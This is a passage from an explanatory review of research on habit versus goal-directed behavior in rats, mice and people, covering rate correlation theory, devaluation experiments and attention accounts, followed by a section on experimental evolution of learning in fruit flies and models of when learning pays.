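The strength of goal-directed control, g, is a weighted average of the latest correlation and the earlier ones. This cannot be the whole explanation of pressing, because rats press steadily on interval schedules where the correlation is close to zero. Perez and Dickinson therefore added a habit system with its own strength, h, which changes after every press:

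after a rewarded press: h ← h + α₊[1 − (h + g)]

after an unrewarded press: h ← h − α₋(h + g)

The learning rates α₊ and α₋ lie between 0 and 1. α₊ is larger because most presses go unrewarded and the habit would otherwise never build up. The term h + g is how strongly the two systems together predict reward, so an unexpected pellet strengthens the habit more than an expected one. The habit system depends on contiguity, meaning that the reward comes right after the response, and it does not store what the reward was.

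The model adds the two strengths to get the probability p of a press in each second:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(Ig + h − C)))

I is 1 if the rat wants the outcome and 0 if the outcome has been completely devalued. C is the total strength at which the rat has a 50% chance of pressing, and τ determines how sharply the probability rises around that point. Devaluation removes g from the sum but does not change h.

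The 1983 experiment is the reason for adding the strengths of the habit and goal-directed systems instead of letting one take over. The ratio and interval rats had the same probability of reward per press, so they should have formed equally strong habits. After devaluation, the ratio rats pressed about as much as the interval rats. The extra pressing that disappeared in the ratio group looks like a goal-directed contribution on top of the habit.

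Perez and Dickinson simulated rats on an interval schedule and on a ratio schedule with the same probability of reward. By the third session, g, the strength of goal-directed control, was about 0.4 on the ratio schedule and close to zero on the interval schedule. With more training, g fell on the ratio schedule too, because the growing habit made the simulated rats press faster and more steadily, so the samples of their pressing became more alike.

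It is easy to work out how large this effect should be. If M is the average number of presses per sample and V is their variance, the correlation on a random ratio schedule should be about

√[nV / (nV + (1 − n)M)]

Suppose a rat averages 10 presses per sample, and one press in 20 produces a pellet. If the number of presses has a standard deviation of 5, its correlation with the number of pellets is about 0.34. If the standard deviation is 1, the correlation is about 0.07, because which samples contain more pellets then depends almost entirely on chance. The rat gets very little evidence that pressing works, even though each press is as likely to produce a pellet as before.

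This would explain why overtraining sometimes produces habits and sometimes doesn't. Perez and Dickinson say that the correlation the animal experiences determines whether its behavior becomes habitual, not the type of schedule or the amount of training. Experiments that report only the schedule and the number of sessions therefore can't easily refute the theory. A proper test has to measure or control the correlation.

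### Free food and delayed food

Adding free food to degrade the contingency also weakens the correlation between pressing and food. Perez and Dickinson describe the first such experiment on freely pressing rats, in which Hammond (1980) made food equally likely in seconds with and without a press. The rats did not keep up their earlier pressing.

The rats may have pressed less because they were busy eating, since the free food greatly increased the number of deliveries. Balleine and Dickinson (1998) controlled for this by varying the type of free food. Their rats first earned one food with a probability of 0.05 per press. The experimenters then added free food with a probability of 0.05 for each second without a press. Some rats got the food they had been earning, and others got a different food. Both groups got about the same amount of food, but the rats whose free food matched their earned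 food pressed less.

Perez and Dickinson's model reproduces this result if it computes a separate correlation for each food. But the result would also follow if rats compared the probability of a particular food with and without a press, so it doesn't favour rate correlation over that explanation.

Delaying food can abolish goal-directed control. Urcelay and Jonkman (2019) delivered food to one group of rats 20 seconds after the press that earned it, and to another group immediately. Devaluing the food reduced pressing only in the group without the delay. In the model, a 20-second delay always puts the press in one sample and its pellet in the next, which weakens the correlation between pressing and food.

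This explanation depends heavily on the length of the samples. Perez and Dickinson report that sample lengths from 10 to 120 seconds give much the same correlations on ordinary ratio and interval schedules. With 120-second samples, however, five in six presses would still fall in the same sample as a pellet that came 20 seconds later, so the delay should be much less disruptive. A simpler explanation is that animals learn what an action produces when the outcome follows it closely.

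### Changing the correlation directly

Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019), in *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*, trained different groups of rats on interval schedules with a strong or a weak correlation between pressing and reward. In the first experiment, devaluation reduced pressing in both groups. In the second, food came less often, and devaluation reduced pressing in neither group. The correlation made no difference in either experiment, but how often food came seemed to matter a great deal.

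A third experiment confirmed that the rate of food matters. According to *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues, 2025), pressing was sensitive to devaluation after moderate training when food became available every 15 seconds on average, but not when it became available every 45 seconds. After longer training, pressing was sensitive on the 45-second schedule as well.

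This last result is the strongest evidence against the theory, which predicts that long training on a random interval schedule will further weaken an already weak correlation. It also suggests that the rats had not formed a habit and simply needed more pellets to learn what the lever produced. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* raises the same possibility for interval schedules in general.

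Hu and colleagues' first experiment seems to contradict Garr's, because the rich schedule produced habits and the lean one did not. But when they cut the rich group's total from about 1,400 outcomes to 470 in a second experiment, devaluation affected that group too. Hu and colleagues suggest that frequent food speeds up both kinds of learning, so a rat on a rich schedule would learn sooner what pressing produces and also form a habit sooner. They argue that correlation could still play a role because prompt rewards make it easier to detect, but they have not tested this.

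Contiguity explains Garr's results more directly. If a rat presses steadily on a random interval schedule, the average press comes about 15 seconds before the next pellet on the rich schedule and about 45 seconds before it on the lean one. But contiguity does not easily explain the original 1983 finding that only the ratio rats were goal-directed. When pellets arrive equally often, a steadily pressing rat waits about as long from a press to the next pellet on an interval schedule as on a ratio schedule. Unless the two groups clustered their presses very differently, something other than delay must have caused the difference.

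### Not knowing when food will come

In *Instrumental uncertainty as a determinant of behavior under interval schedules of reinforcement*, DeRusso, Fan and colleagues (2010) kept the average interval at 60 seconds and varied how predictable it was. For one group of mice, a pellet became available exactly every 60 seconds. For a second group, it became available with probability 0.5 every 30 seconds, and for a third with probability 0.1 every 6 seconds.

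After two sessions on these schedules, all three groups pressed less for a food if they had just eaten their fill of it. After four more sessions, only the mice on the fixed schedule still did. The experimenters then reversed the rule, so that a pellet came every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed, and each press delayed it. Mice from the fixed schedule cut their pressing more than mice from the least predictable schedule.

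The feedback functions of the three schedules are almost the same, but the mice behaved very differently on them. On the fixed schedule, they learned to time the interval and pressed mostly towards its end. On the random schedules, they pressed at a steady rate, so they collected each pellet soon after it became available, but most of their presses came long before any food. DeRusso and colleagues compare this to constantly checking for an email from someone who writes at unpredictable times.

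DeRusso and colleagues concluded that poor contiguity produced the habits. Presses came much closer in time to the next pellet on the fixed schedule, while the correlation between presses and pellets was about the same on all three schedules. Perez and Dickinson cite the same experiment as support for their theory, arguing that mice that speed up and slow down their pressing within each interval keep experiencing this correlation however long they train.

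The measurements do not settle this. DeRusso and colleagues calculated the correlation from bins of a fifth of a second, a hundred times shorter than the samples in Perez and Dickinson's model, so the two correlations are different quantities. DeRusso and colleagues also did not control contiguity directly. It changed because the mice adapted to the schedule, and other things may have changed with it. In Garr's last experiment, goal-directed pressing was also stronger and appeared sooner on fixed schedules than on random ones, but it eventually appeared on the random ones too, which neither explanation of the mice's behavior predicts.

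### Habits without a habit system

A rat might also keep pressing for a food it no longer wants because pressing has become a step on the way to other activities. Yamada and Toda (2023) modeled this idea in *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network*. In their model, each activity in the chamber, such as pressing, sniffing, grooming or walking, is a point in a network. Moving from one activity to another can link them, and a link is more likely to form if that move has led to reward.

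The simulated rat chooses activities in proportion to their expected reward, then takes the shortest route through the network to the chosen activity. Before devaluation, pressing the lever has a value of 1 and each other activity has a value of 0.001. Devaluation sets the value of pressing to 0, so the rat never chooses it as a destination. But if reward has linked most other activities to pressing, the shortest route between two of them often runs through pressing, so the rat still presses the lever along the way.

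In their first simulation, Yamada and Toda strengthened the links by hand. The more links ran through the lever, the less devaluation reduced pressing. In a second simulation, the model reproduced the effects of longer training, interval schedules and a choice between actions. The model used one system that always chooses by the outcome's current value, so a rat could fail the devaluation test without a separate habit system.

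The model's weak point is its assumption about how rats move between behaviors. A real rat can go from sniffing to grooming without touching the lever, and it is not obvious why past rewards for pressing should stop it from doing so. The model also has no obvious counterparts to the two sets of brain regions where damage to one removes habits and damage to the other removes goal-directed control.

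### Starting a burst and continuing it

The accounts so far treat all presses alike, but animals and people usually respond in bouts separated by pauses. Reed argues in *Reinforcer devaluation affects within-bout responses to a greater degree than bout-initiation responses* that starting a bout is a habit, while continuing it is goal-directed. Earlier work had found that people and animals start more bouts when rewards are more frequent overall, whatever the schedule, and make more responses within each bout on ratio schedules. If devaluation shortens bouts without making them less frequent, it will have a larger effect on ratio schedules simply because they produce more of the responses it affects.

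Reed tested this with an investment game. People pressed the space bar to invest in two fictitious countries. Each press cost one unit of currency and sometimes returned 40. They then learned that one country's currency had collapsed to a thousandth of its value, and continued the game without seeing any returns. Reed counted a press as the start of a bout if it came more than a second after the previous one.

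On ratio schedules, devaluation reduced responding within bouts but not the number of bouts. On interval schedules, it had little effect unless the intervals were short, which agrees with what Garr and colleagues found in rats. Two further experiments came closer to testing rate correlation theory. One changed how strongly responding affected reward, and the other trained people beforehand to respond at either a varied or a steady rate. Devaluation had an effect only when responding substantially affected reward and people varied their responding enough to notice this.

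This is the best evidence for the theory because it comes from varying both factors that should matter under the theory. It conflicts with Garr's results, possibly because people and rats differ. People in an investment game know they are looking for a rule, and they pay for every response, so they have good reason to notice whether responding faster is worth it. Another of Reed's findings fits the theory less well. Devaluation had a larger effect on longer ratios, where each response is less likely to be rewarded and the rate correlation should therefore be lower.

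It is also unclear whether Reed's division holds for rats. Garr and Delamater studied two-press sequences in rats and found that devaluation delayed the start of the sequence after 20 days of training, which is the opposite of Reed's pattern. After 60 days, it delayed the finish, which is closer to Reed's pattern. But a fixed sequence differs from a bout of identical presses, and Reed's study was the first direct test of how devaluation affects bouts.

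### Predictions that separate the accounts

Rate correlation theory predicts that withholding food and giving it for free have very different effects, although both make pressing pointless. When no food arrives, the model cannot compute a correlation, so it keeps the last value. Pressing still fades, because each unrewarded press lowers h until it becomes negative and cancels g. The rat should therefore remain sensitive to devaluation if it starts pressing again. Rescorla (1993) tested rats that had stopped pressing and then resumed for a different food. Devaluing the original food reduced their pressing as much as it did in rats that had never stopped.

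Free food, by contrast, keeps giving the model samples in which pressing and food are unrelated, so g should fall to zero. If a rat given free food went back to pressing, devaluing the food should no longer affect how much it pressed. Perez and Dickinson knew of no experiment that had tested this. It would be worth testing because the contiguity account doesn't imply that rats should lose their knowledge that pressing produces food while presses are still promptly rewarded.

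An experimenter could test contiguity against correlation by delaying every pellet by 20 seconds on a schedule where pressing faster for several minutes earns clearly more food. A rat could then learn what pressing does only if it tracks rates over minutes, because no pellet would closely follow the press that earned it. The reverse test would keep presses close to pellets but make the amount of food independent of the overall rate of pressing.

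Researchers could test the network model by filming rats. If Yamada and Toda are right, a rat that keeps pressing for a devalued food should do so mainly between two other activities. If the sight of the lever triggers the press, as in the usual account of habit, pressing should not depend on what the rat does next. The same recordings would show whether devaluation makes rats start fewer bouts of pressing or only cut them short.

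## Experiments on predictability, choice and surprise

In most of the experiments on ratio and interval schedules, the lever was in the chamber for the whole session, and the rat had no cue for when pressing might be rewarded. Everyday habits usually have a more specific trigger. To study such habits, Thrailkill, Trask and colleagues (2018), in *Stimulus Control of Actions and Habits*, rewarded rats for pressing a lever only while a tone was on.

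Rate correlation theory implies that such rats should stay goal-directed. They press and eat mostly during the tone, so pressing and food keep rising and falling together however long training lasts.

### Tones that always bring food

The tone lasted 30 seconds. While it was on, pressing earned food on an interval schedule averaging 30 seconds. The rats made 30 to 40 presses a minute during the tone and no more than 10 a minute when it was off.

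These rats, mentioned earlier, were still sensitive to devaluation after 66 sessions. By then a rat had made about 1,054 rewarded presses, whereas about 360 can produce a habit when the lever is always active.

When Thrailkill and colleagues lengthened the tone to eight minutes, extended training did produce a habit. Rate correlation theory can accommodate this, because eight minutes is longer than the 400 seconds that Perez and Dickinson's simulated rat remembers, so for part of each tone it would remember only steady pressing. But lengthening the tone also meant that every tone brought food. The short tones had done so only about half the time, because the wait for food was often longer than the tone.

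The last experiment separated the two changes by using 30-second tones throughout. One group could earn food in every tone and the other in only half of them. Both groups earned food at the same overall rate, which was possible because a rat could earn more than one pellet in a tone. Devaluation reduced pressing in the group that earned food in half the tones, whereas the group that earned it in every tone had formed a habit.

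This is hard to reconcile with rate correlation theory, which if anything predicts the reverse. When every tone brings food, periods of pressing reliably contain food, but when only half the tones do, many periods contain a lot of pressing and no food, which weakens the correlation.

### Attention to a predictable action

Thrailkill and colleagues suggest that rats pay less attention to what they are doing once its result becomes predictable. They based this on the Pearce-Hall model of 1980, which describes how animals learn that one event signals another. In the model, an animal pays attention to a signal if what followed it last time was surprising. In its simplest form,

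attention to the signal = |reward received − reward expected|

Suppose a reward has a value of 1. If every tone brings a reward, the rat comes to expect 1 and its attention falls to zero. If half the tones do, it comes to expect about 0.5 and is wrong by about 0.5 each time, so it keeps paying attention. Rats behave roughly like this with visual signals. They keep turning towards a signal if food follows it half the time, but stop if food always follows it.

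More speculatively, Thrailkill and colleagues assume that attention to pressing follows the same rule as attention to signals, and that a rat pressing without attention does not think of the pellet. Their evidence is how much the rats pressed after devaluation, which does not measure attention directly.

The psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh had proposed a different rule in 1975, under which animals attend to the best predictor of reward and ignore weaker ones. A tone that always brings food would then draw attention away from the press, but a less reliable tone would not. This rule also better explains the difference between ratio and interval schedules. On a ratio schedule, pressing faster reliably brings more food, so under the Pearce-Hall rule rats should stop attending to their pressing and form habits. Under Mackintosh's rule they should keep attending to it, which fits what Dickinson,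 Nicholas and Adams found.

Thrailkill and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2021 with six-second tones and food available about ten times as often. Both groups heard the same number of rewarded tones, but one group also heard as many unrewarded ones. Again, rats formed a habit when every tone brought food and stayed goal-directed when only half did.

The exception was when the lever itself served as the cue. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slides into the chamber, the fifth press earns a reward, and the lever withdraws. With this cue, rats formed a habit whether food was available every time the lever appeared or only half the time. The unrewarded trials also had little effect on how fast they pressed.

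Thrailkill and colleagues suggest that the arrival of a lever is so noticeable that occasional trials without a reward barely weaken the rats' expectation of one. They had suspected before the experiment that predictability might matter less with this cue, because rats had learned to respond to the lever faster than to the tone. They do not claim to understand the difference completely.

Fixed intervals are also hard to reconcile with the idea that predictable rewards produce habits. Food that becomes available every 60 seconds is more predictable than food on a random schedule, yet when DeRusso and colleagues trained mice on both, only those on the fixed schedule stayed goal-directed. *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats* suggests that this is because tracking elapsed time takes sustained attention, which keeps habits from being expressed.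 Rats on a fixed 60-second schedule formed habits when the experimenters gave them cues that made tracking time unnecessary, although the cues made the food no more or less predictable.

So attention may matter even where predictability does not explain it. Uncertainty about which food will come does not seem to help keep behavior goal-directed. In an undergraduate project, *The Role of Mixed Versus Consistent Reinforcers in Habit Development*, Woodard (2020) compared rats that earned a mixture of sugar and grain pellets with rats that always earned the same kind. Both groups were goal-directed in one experiment and habitual in a second with more training.

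### Two actions for two foods

Rats trained with two actions for two foods generally stay goal-directed, but they also eat a more varied diet than rats trained with one action. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) tested whether the varied diet was what kept them goal-directed. One group of rats had two levers, available together, that each earned a different food on an interval schedule averaging 60 seconds. A second group had one lever that earned one of the foods, and got the other food free about as often.

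After 20 sessions, the experimenters devalued one food by pairing it with illness. Rats trained with two levers then pressed much less for the devalued food, while rats trained with one lever pressed as much as before. Both groups had eaten both foods throughout, so a varied diet cannot explain the difference. The two-lever rats showed the same effect whether they had one or both levers during the test, so, as Perez and Dickinson point out, the effect came from the training rather than from having a choice in the test.

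Their explanation is that switching maintains the correlation between the rates of pressing and reward. While a rat works the left lever, it makes no right presses and gets no right-lever food. When it switches to the right lever, both increase. Kosaki and Dickinson's rats switched about every 10 seconds. In simulated rats that switched at this rate, goal-directed control still contributed substantially to behavior after habits had reached full strength.

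The explanation requires the two foods to differ. If both levers earn the same food, it keeps arriving whichever lever the rat presses, so neither lever's presses correlate with it. Holland (2004) had found that after long training with two actions, rats were sensitive to devaluation if the actions earned different foods but not if they earned the same food.

Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, looked for positive evidence of habit by training rats to make one response to one signal and a different response to another, with the same outcome for both. Devaluing that outcome did not reduce responding. Each signal still brought out its own response, which rules out the possibility that the rats were confused or responding at random.

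Young children also seem to benefit from having a choice. In a touch-screen task developed by Klossek, Russell and Dickinson (2008), children touch butterfly icons to play clips from two cartoons. In a later experiment with 42 three- and four-year-olds, half saw both icons on every trial and half saw one at a time. Each child watched about ten clips from each cartoon, then saw clips from one cartoon repeatedly until it lost its novelty. In a final minute without clips, the children who had been able to choose favoured the icon for the other cartoon, while the rest touched both icons about equally.

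Unlike Kosaki and Dickinson's one-lever rats, all these children had earned both outcomes by their own actions. But about twenty trials is very little time to form a habit. The children who saw one icon at a time may never have been goal-directed in this task, so the experiment is better evidence that choice helps children learn what their actions produce than that it keeps goal-directed behavior from becoming habitual.

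### Two levers in turn

The multiple-schedule experiments by Hu and colleagues tested whether rats need both options at once. Their rats also had two levers, but only one was in the chamber at a time. In the first experiment, the levers alternated every five minutes, with a one-minute break between them, for 15 sessions. Each lever earned a different food in the first two experiments, and both earned the same food in the third. The experimenters then devalued food through illness.

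| Experiment | Average wait for food | Rewards earned per lever | Devaluation reduced pressing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 seconds | about 700 | No |
| 1 | 90 seconds | about 235 | Yes |
| 2 | 15 seconds | about 235 | Yes |
| 2 | 90 seconds | about 700 | Yes |
| 3 | 15 seconds | about 235 | Yes |
| 3 | 90 seconds | about 700 | Yes |

Only the combination of frequent food and many rewards produced a habit. The evidence for this habit is fairly weak, because it comes from 12 rats and the difference between the two groups' devaluation effects in the first experiment was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The rats had clearly learned to dislike the devalued food, since both groups pressed less on the lever that delivered it when pressing earned food again.

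The evidence that rats can stay goal-directed with one lever at a time is stronger, and it conflicts with both the idea that they need a free choice and Perez and Dickinson's version of rate correlation theory. In the second experiment, rats on the 90-second schedule spent about 24 minutes with each lever before it changed. A rat whose memory covered only 400 seconds would have no memory of the other lever for most of that time. Hu and colleagues conclude that the theory must assume a longer memory that can combine separate episodes in the same chamber.

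Predictability does not explain the results either. In the first experiment, a five-minute turn on the 90-second schedule yielded about four rewards, so the lever's arrival reliably signaled food, yet the rats did not form a habit.

The third experiment conflicts with Holland's finding that two actions for the same food become habits. Hu and colleagues' rats stayed goal-directed even though they earned more rewards in total than Holland's, about 950 compared with 810. The most likely reason is that Holland used the same schedule for both actions, while Hu and colleagues used a different schedule for each, which may have helped their rats distinguish what each lever did.

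Devaluation reduced pressing more on the 15-second lever than on the 90-second lever, yet the rats that disliked the food maintained more of their earlier pressing rate on the 15-second lever. This is the main evidence for Hu and colleagues' suggestion that frequent rewards strengthen both goal-directed control and habit. If they are right, one response can be more sensitive to devaluation than another and also more persistent after it.

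### Restoring goal-directed control

If a habit forms because a rat has stopped attending to its pressing, a surprise might reverse it. In *Unexpected food outcomes can return a habit to goal-directed action*, Bouton, Broomer and colleagues (2020) trained rats extensively on an interval schedule with either grain or sugar pellets. In the final session, half the rats unexpectedly earned the other kind. The experimenters then paired the original pellet with illness. Rats that had not been surprised kept pressing, as expected of a habit, but rats that had received the new pellet pressed less.

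Another experiment used a surprise unrelated to the lever. After long training and devaluation, some rats unexpectedly got a different kind of pellet in their home cages for 30 minutes just before the test. Among these rats, those that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed less than those that had not. Loss of appetite cannot explain this difference, since both groups had eaten beforehand. Without the unexpected meal, rats pressed about equally whether or not they disliked the earned food.

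This may explain why, as Watson and colleagues note, experimenters detect habits less reliably when they devalue a food by letting animals eat their fill of it. The meal may restore goal-directed control. Bouton and colleagues had difficulty finding habits with this method after long training. In the lever-insertion experiments, rats working for pellets pressed less after eating their fill but not after illness had put them off the food. Garr and Delamater also fed their rats before testing, so the rats that still seemed goal-directed after 60 sessions may have had a habit that the meal interrupted. But a meal does not always have this effect. Schreiner and Gremel's mice also ate their fill, and those trained on an interval schedule kept pressing.

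A change of place can also make a habitual action goal-directed again. Steinfeld and Bouton (2021) gave rats a little training in one chamber, then enough to produce a habit in a second that looked, smelled and felt different. After the experimenters devalued the food in both chambers, the rats still pressed out of habit in the second but were goal-directed in the first. In a further experiment, they were also goal-directed in a third chamber where they had never been trained to press.

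The meal in the home cage gave the rats no information about the lever, and no food came during the test. They could have pressed less only if they still knew that pressing produced the pellet they now disliked. Long training had left that knowledge intact, but the rats had not been using it. Killcross and Coutureau's experiment on rats with infralimbic damage used a different method and supports the same conclusion.

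In Perez and Dickinson's model, long training weakens goal-directed control. A meal away from the lever would not restore that control, because it would not change the remembered correlation between pressing and food. In Daw, Niv and Dayan's proposal, both goal-directed and habitual control remain available, and the animal uses whichever makes the more certain predictions. Goal-directed control could therefore return in principle, but it is not obvious why a meal elsewhere would make a rat less certain of what pressing is worth.

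Bouton proposes that habits resemble extinction, the fading of a response that no longer earns anything. Extinguished responses often return when the animal is moved to a different place, because the newer learning suppresses the older learning mainly where the newer learning happened. A habit might suppress goal-directed control in the same way, and an unexpected meal might restore that control by acting as a change of circumstances. Alternatively, the surprise might make the rat pay attention again. The existing experiments fit either explanation.

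Bouton has also suggested that de Wit and colleagues may have produced habits in people, but some unnoticed feature of their procedure then switched the habits off. That is possible, but until someone identifies the feature, the same suggestion could explain away any failure to find a habit.

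## Evidence on the evolution of learning

Natural selection had already shaped the ability to learn in the rats and people in these experiments. Many animals respond to similar problems with inborn behavior instead. Biologists usually explain learning as an adaptation to changing environments, but very fast change can select against it. An insect born with a preference for one plant will do badly if that plant becomes unsuitable, while an insect that learns can switch to another. If conditions change so fast that what the insect learns is soon wrong, however, it would do better to ignore its experience.

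### Change between generations and within a lifetime

The biologist David Stephens addressed this puzzle in *Change, Regularity, and Value in the Evolution of Animal Learning* (1991) by separating the effects of change between generations from those of change within a lifetime. Selection favours learning when the best choice differs from one generation to the next but stays the same long enough within a lifetime for experience to be a good guide. The table applies this to an insect choosing where to lay its eggs.

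| Does the best choice change between generations? | Does it change unpredictably within a lifetime? | What selection favours | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | An inborn preference | The same plant is always safe for eggs |
| Yes | No | Learning | A different plant is safe each year, but it stays safe all season |
| No | Yes | An inborn preference for the best choice on average | The same plant is safe on most days every year, but yesterday is no guide to today |
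| Yes | Yes | A fixed rule that ignores experience | Any plant may be safe on any day |

If the same plant is always safe for its eggs, an insect that has to learn this wastes time and eggs finding out something it could have inherited. If the safe plant changes from day to day, what the insect learns soon stops being useful. Whether change is too fast for learning to help depends on how quickly the animal learns. A bee whose best flower changes every week can still benefit from learning if it needs only an hour to find the new one. Researchers have reproduced this trade-off in trained neural networks.

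### Testing the theory on fruit flies

Such a theory is hard to test by comparing species, because nobody knows exactly how their past environments changed. Experimental evolution avoids this problem: researchers keep populations of a short-lived animal under chosen conditions for many generations and see what evolves. Dunlap and Stephens (2009) did this with fruit flies in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*.

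They varied the fixity of the best action, which is how consistently the same choice is best, and the reliability of experience, which is how often experience points to the right choice. Simple arithmetic shows why both should matter. Suppose a fly chooses between two foods, and either mistake is equally costly. Let p be the probability that its inborn favourite is the better food, and q the probability that its experience points to the better food. A fly that ignores experience is right with probability p, and a fly that follows experience is right with probability q. Learning is worth having if

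q − p > c

where c is the cost of being able to learn, measured in the same units. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.9, learning makes the fly right 40 percentage points more often. If p is 0.95, the same reliable experience makes it right less often, and learning would not pay even if it cost nothing.

*Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009) reports that, in an experiment lasting 30 generations, the interaction between the fixity of the best choice and the reliability of experience determined where learning evolved. The theory predicts this interaction because learning should evolve only when the best choice changes and experience is reliable.

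In a second experiment, published in 2014, Dunlap and Stephens tested whether selection also determines what animals learn about. Rats readily learn to avoid a sweet drink that is followed by sickness, but not one followed by a shock to the feet. Psychologists call this prepared learning, and experimenters rely on it when they devalue a food by making rats ill. Dunlap and Stephens varied how reliably smells and colours predicted quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid, for different populations of flies. After 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever cue had been reliable for their population.

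### Selecting flies for learning

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki had earlier bred flies under conditions meant to favour learning. *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) describes the procedure. In each generation, 150 flies from each of eight populations could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one of the jellies contained bitter quinine. Fresh jellies without quinine then replaced both, and the flies had another six hours to lay. The experimenters bred the next generation from eggs laid in the last three hours on the flavour that had not contained quinine.

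The bitter jelly was pineapple in one generation and orange in the next, so the best choice changed every generation but stayed the same throughout a fly's laying period, as in the second row of the table. Eight control populations went through the same procedure without quinine, so they could not tell which jelly was better.

At first, the quinine did not affect where the flies laid their eggs after it was removed. From about generation 15, the experimental flies consistently avoided the jelly that had been bitter. When neither jelly had contained quinine, they chose between the two just as the control flies did, so they had not evolved a different inborn preference.

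In further tests, the experimental flies changed their preference after a single 45-minute exposure to a bitter jelly, while the control flies needed three to five. After seven exposures, the two groups avoided the jelly about equally. The experimental flies also remembered longer. They still avoided the jelly three hours after training, while the control flies showed no detectable avoidance after two hours.

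Mery estimated that better learning gave the experimental flies a 15% fitness advantage by generation 23. Without training, the flies laid about 58% of their eggs on orange. Because the right jelly alternated between generations, 58% of their eggs were in the right place in one generation and 42% in the next. Reproductive success multiplies over generations, so the appropriate average is the geometric mean, √(0.58 × 0.42), or about 0.49. A 15% improvement on that is equivalent to laying only about 57% of eggs in the right place every generation. Selection had produced flies whose experience usefully biased their choice of jelly, but most still laid many eggs on the wrong one.

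The flies' learning improved with apple and tomato jellies as well as with orange and pineapple. Kawecki reports in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* that they were also better at learning to avoid an airborne smell that came with violent shaking. These results may still be consistent with the experiment on prepared learning, in which selection made flies better at learning about particular signals. The jellies and the shaking task both required flies to learn about smells, so selection may have improved learning about smells in general without improving learning about colours.

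Another experiment selected flies directly for avoiding a smell associated with shaking, but their learning did not improve. However useful better learning would be, a population can evolve it only with suitable genetic variation.

### What learning costs the flies

Flies can evolve to learn much faster in a few dozen generations. One likely reason wild flies have not already done so is that better learning makes them worse at other things.

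Mery put ten eggs from an experimental or control population in a vial with ten eggs from a standard white-eyed strain, so that the larvae had to compete for food. With plenty of food, the experimental and control larvae did equally well. When food was very scarce, control flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, but experimental flies only about 55% in theirs. The larvae had never had to learn anything about the jellies, so merely having the ability to learn made them weaker competitors. Crossing the experimental populations with each other did not remove this weakness, as it should have if inbreeding during selection were the cause.

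Flies that had to use their learning ability every day also laid fewer eggs than similar flies with nothing to learn. Frequent change within a lifetime may therefore select against learning, even when the animal can keep up with the changes, because each new round of learning reduces its reproduction.

Females from the selected populations also had lifespans 15% shorter than control females, and males had lifespans 10% shorter than control males. In other experiments, flies bred to age slowly became poor learners, as did flies bred to develop on very poor food. Kawecki thinks the effect on larvae matters more in nature, where flies seldom live long enough to show signs of ageing. Two independent experiments found no trade-off between learning and resistance to parasites that attack the larvae.

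### Learning when the best choice never changes

Learning can improve over generations even where the same choice is always best, which one would not expect given these costs. In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) bred some fruit fly populations only from eggs laid on orange jelly and others only from eggs laid on pineapple jelly. Some of the populations also had the chance to learn which jelly to choose, because the wrong one was bitter for the first three hours. Learning improved in the populations that had this chance.

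This result doesn't refute Stephens, but it shows that the first row of the table is based on the assumption that the animal has already inherited the right preference. Such a preference takes many generations to evolve, and until then learning can compensate for the lack of it. A species may therefore learn a particular thing well even if that thing didn't keep changing in the environment where the species evolved.

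Learning also affected how fast the inborn preference evolved. Among populations bred from orange, those with the chance to learn evolved a weaker inborn preference for orange than those without it, but among populations bred from pineapple, those with the chance to learn evolved a stronger one for pineapple.

Kawecki hypothesizes that the outcome depended on the flies' existing preference for laying eggs on orange. When orange was the right choice, learning helped flies with a weaker preference for it catch up with the rest, so selection had less difference to act on. When pineapple was the right choice, flies with a strong preference for orange seldom tried pineapple and so learned little about it. Flies with a weaker preference tried both and learned more, which increased their advantage. Mery and Kawecki did not rule out other explanations. But an outer loop that can improve both inborn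 responses and learning will not always replace learning with an inborn response, even when the task stays the same.

### The value and the efficiency of learning

It is tempting to assume that animals will evolve to learn whatever is easiest to learn. Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009), in *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior*, found that this is often wrong. They simulated animals that search for food in patches, use up the food as they go, and must decide when to move on. An animal leaves a patch when finding one more unit of food takes longer than a threshold, τ. Some simulated animals inherit the best constant threshold for their environment. Learners inherit a starting threshold and adjust it after each patch:

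τ ← (1 − γ)τ + γT

T is the average time spent per unit of food from the latest patch, including travel time to it. The learning factor γ, also inherited, determines how much weight that patch gets.

The value of learning is how much more food a learner gets than an animal with a constant threshold. Its efficiency is how well the learner uses experience to estimate conditions in the habitat. Learning is most efficient when food comes at a steady rate, patches are alike and conditions hardly change. But if conditions don't change at all, the inherited threshold is right and learning has no value. Learning becomes more valuable when food grows more plentiful over the season, because the best threshold keeps changing.

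Eliassen and colleagues give the example of an arctic fox. In early spring it may find a reindeer that has starved to death, a large meal but a rare and nearly random one, so trying to learn where reindeer die would probably waste time. A few months later the fox hunts eggs and chicks on a cliff. Learning is more likely to help there, because the fox succeeds often and some places are regularly better than others. In the simulations, when food came in large, irregular amounts, animals that tried to judge each patch did worse than animals that stayed for a fixed time, because they often misjudged it.

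Differences between patches make it more important for an animal to judge the patch it is in, but harder to learn about the habitat as a whole, since any one patch is a poor guide to the rest. The benefit of learning also depends on whether food increases or declines over the season. Learning had no net benefit when food declined, because learners do most of their sampling early, when food was most plentiful and they missed the most food by sampling instead of feeding.

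The simulations probably overstate the advantage of learning over inherited strategies, because they compare it with a constant inherited threshold. Food changed in the same way each season, so an animal could instead have inherited a timetable of thresholds. Real animals have such timetables. Some birds, for example, begin courtship when the days lengthen. Learning would have a clearer advantage over a timetable if the trend differed from year to year, which again is change between generations. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) warns that models of learning define change in markedly different ways, and that few experiments have tested them directly.

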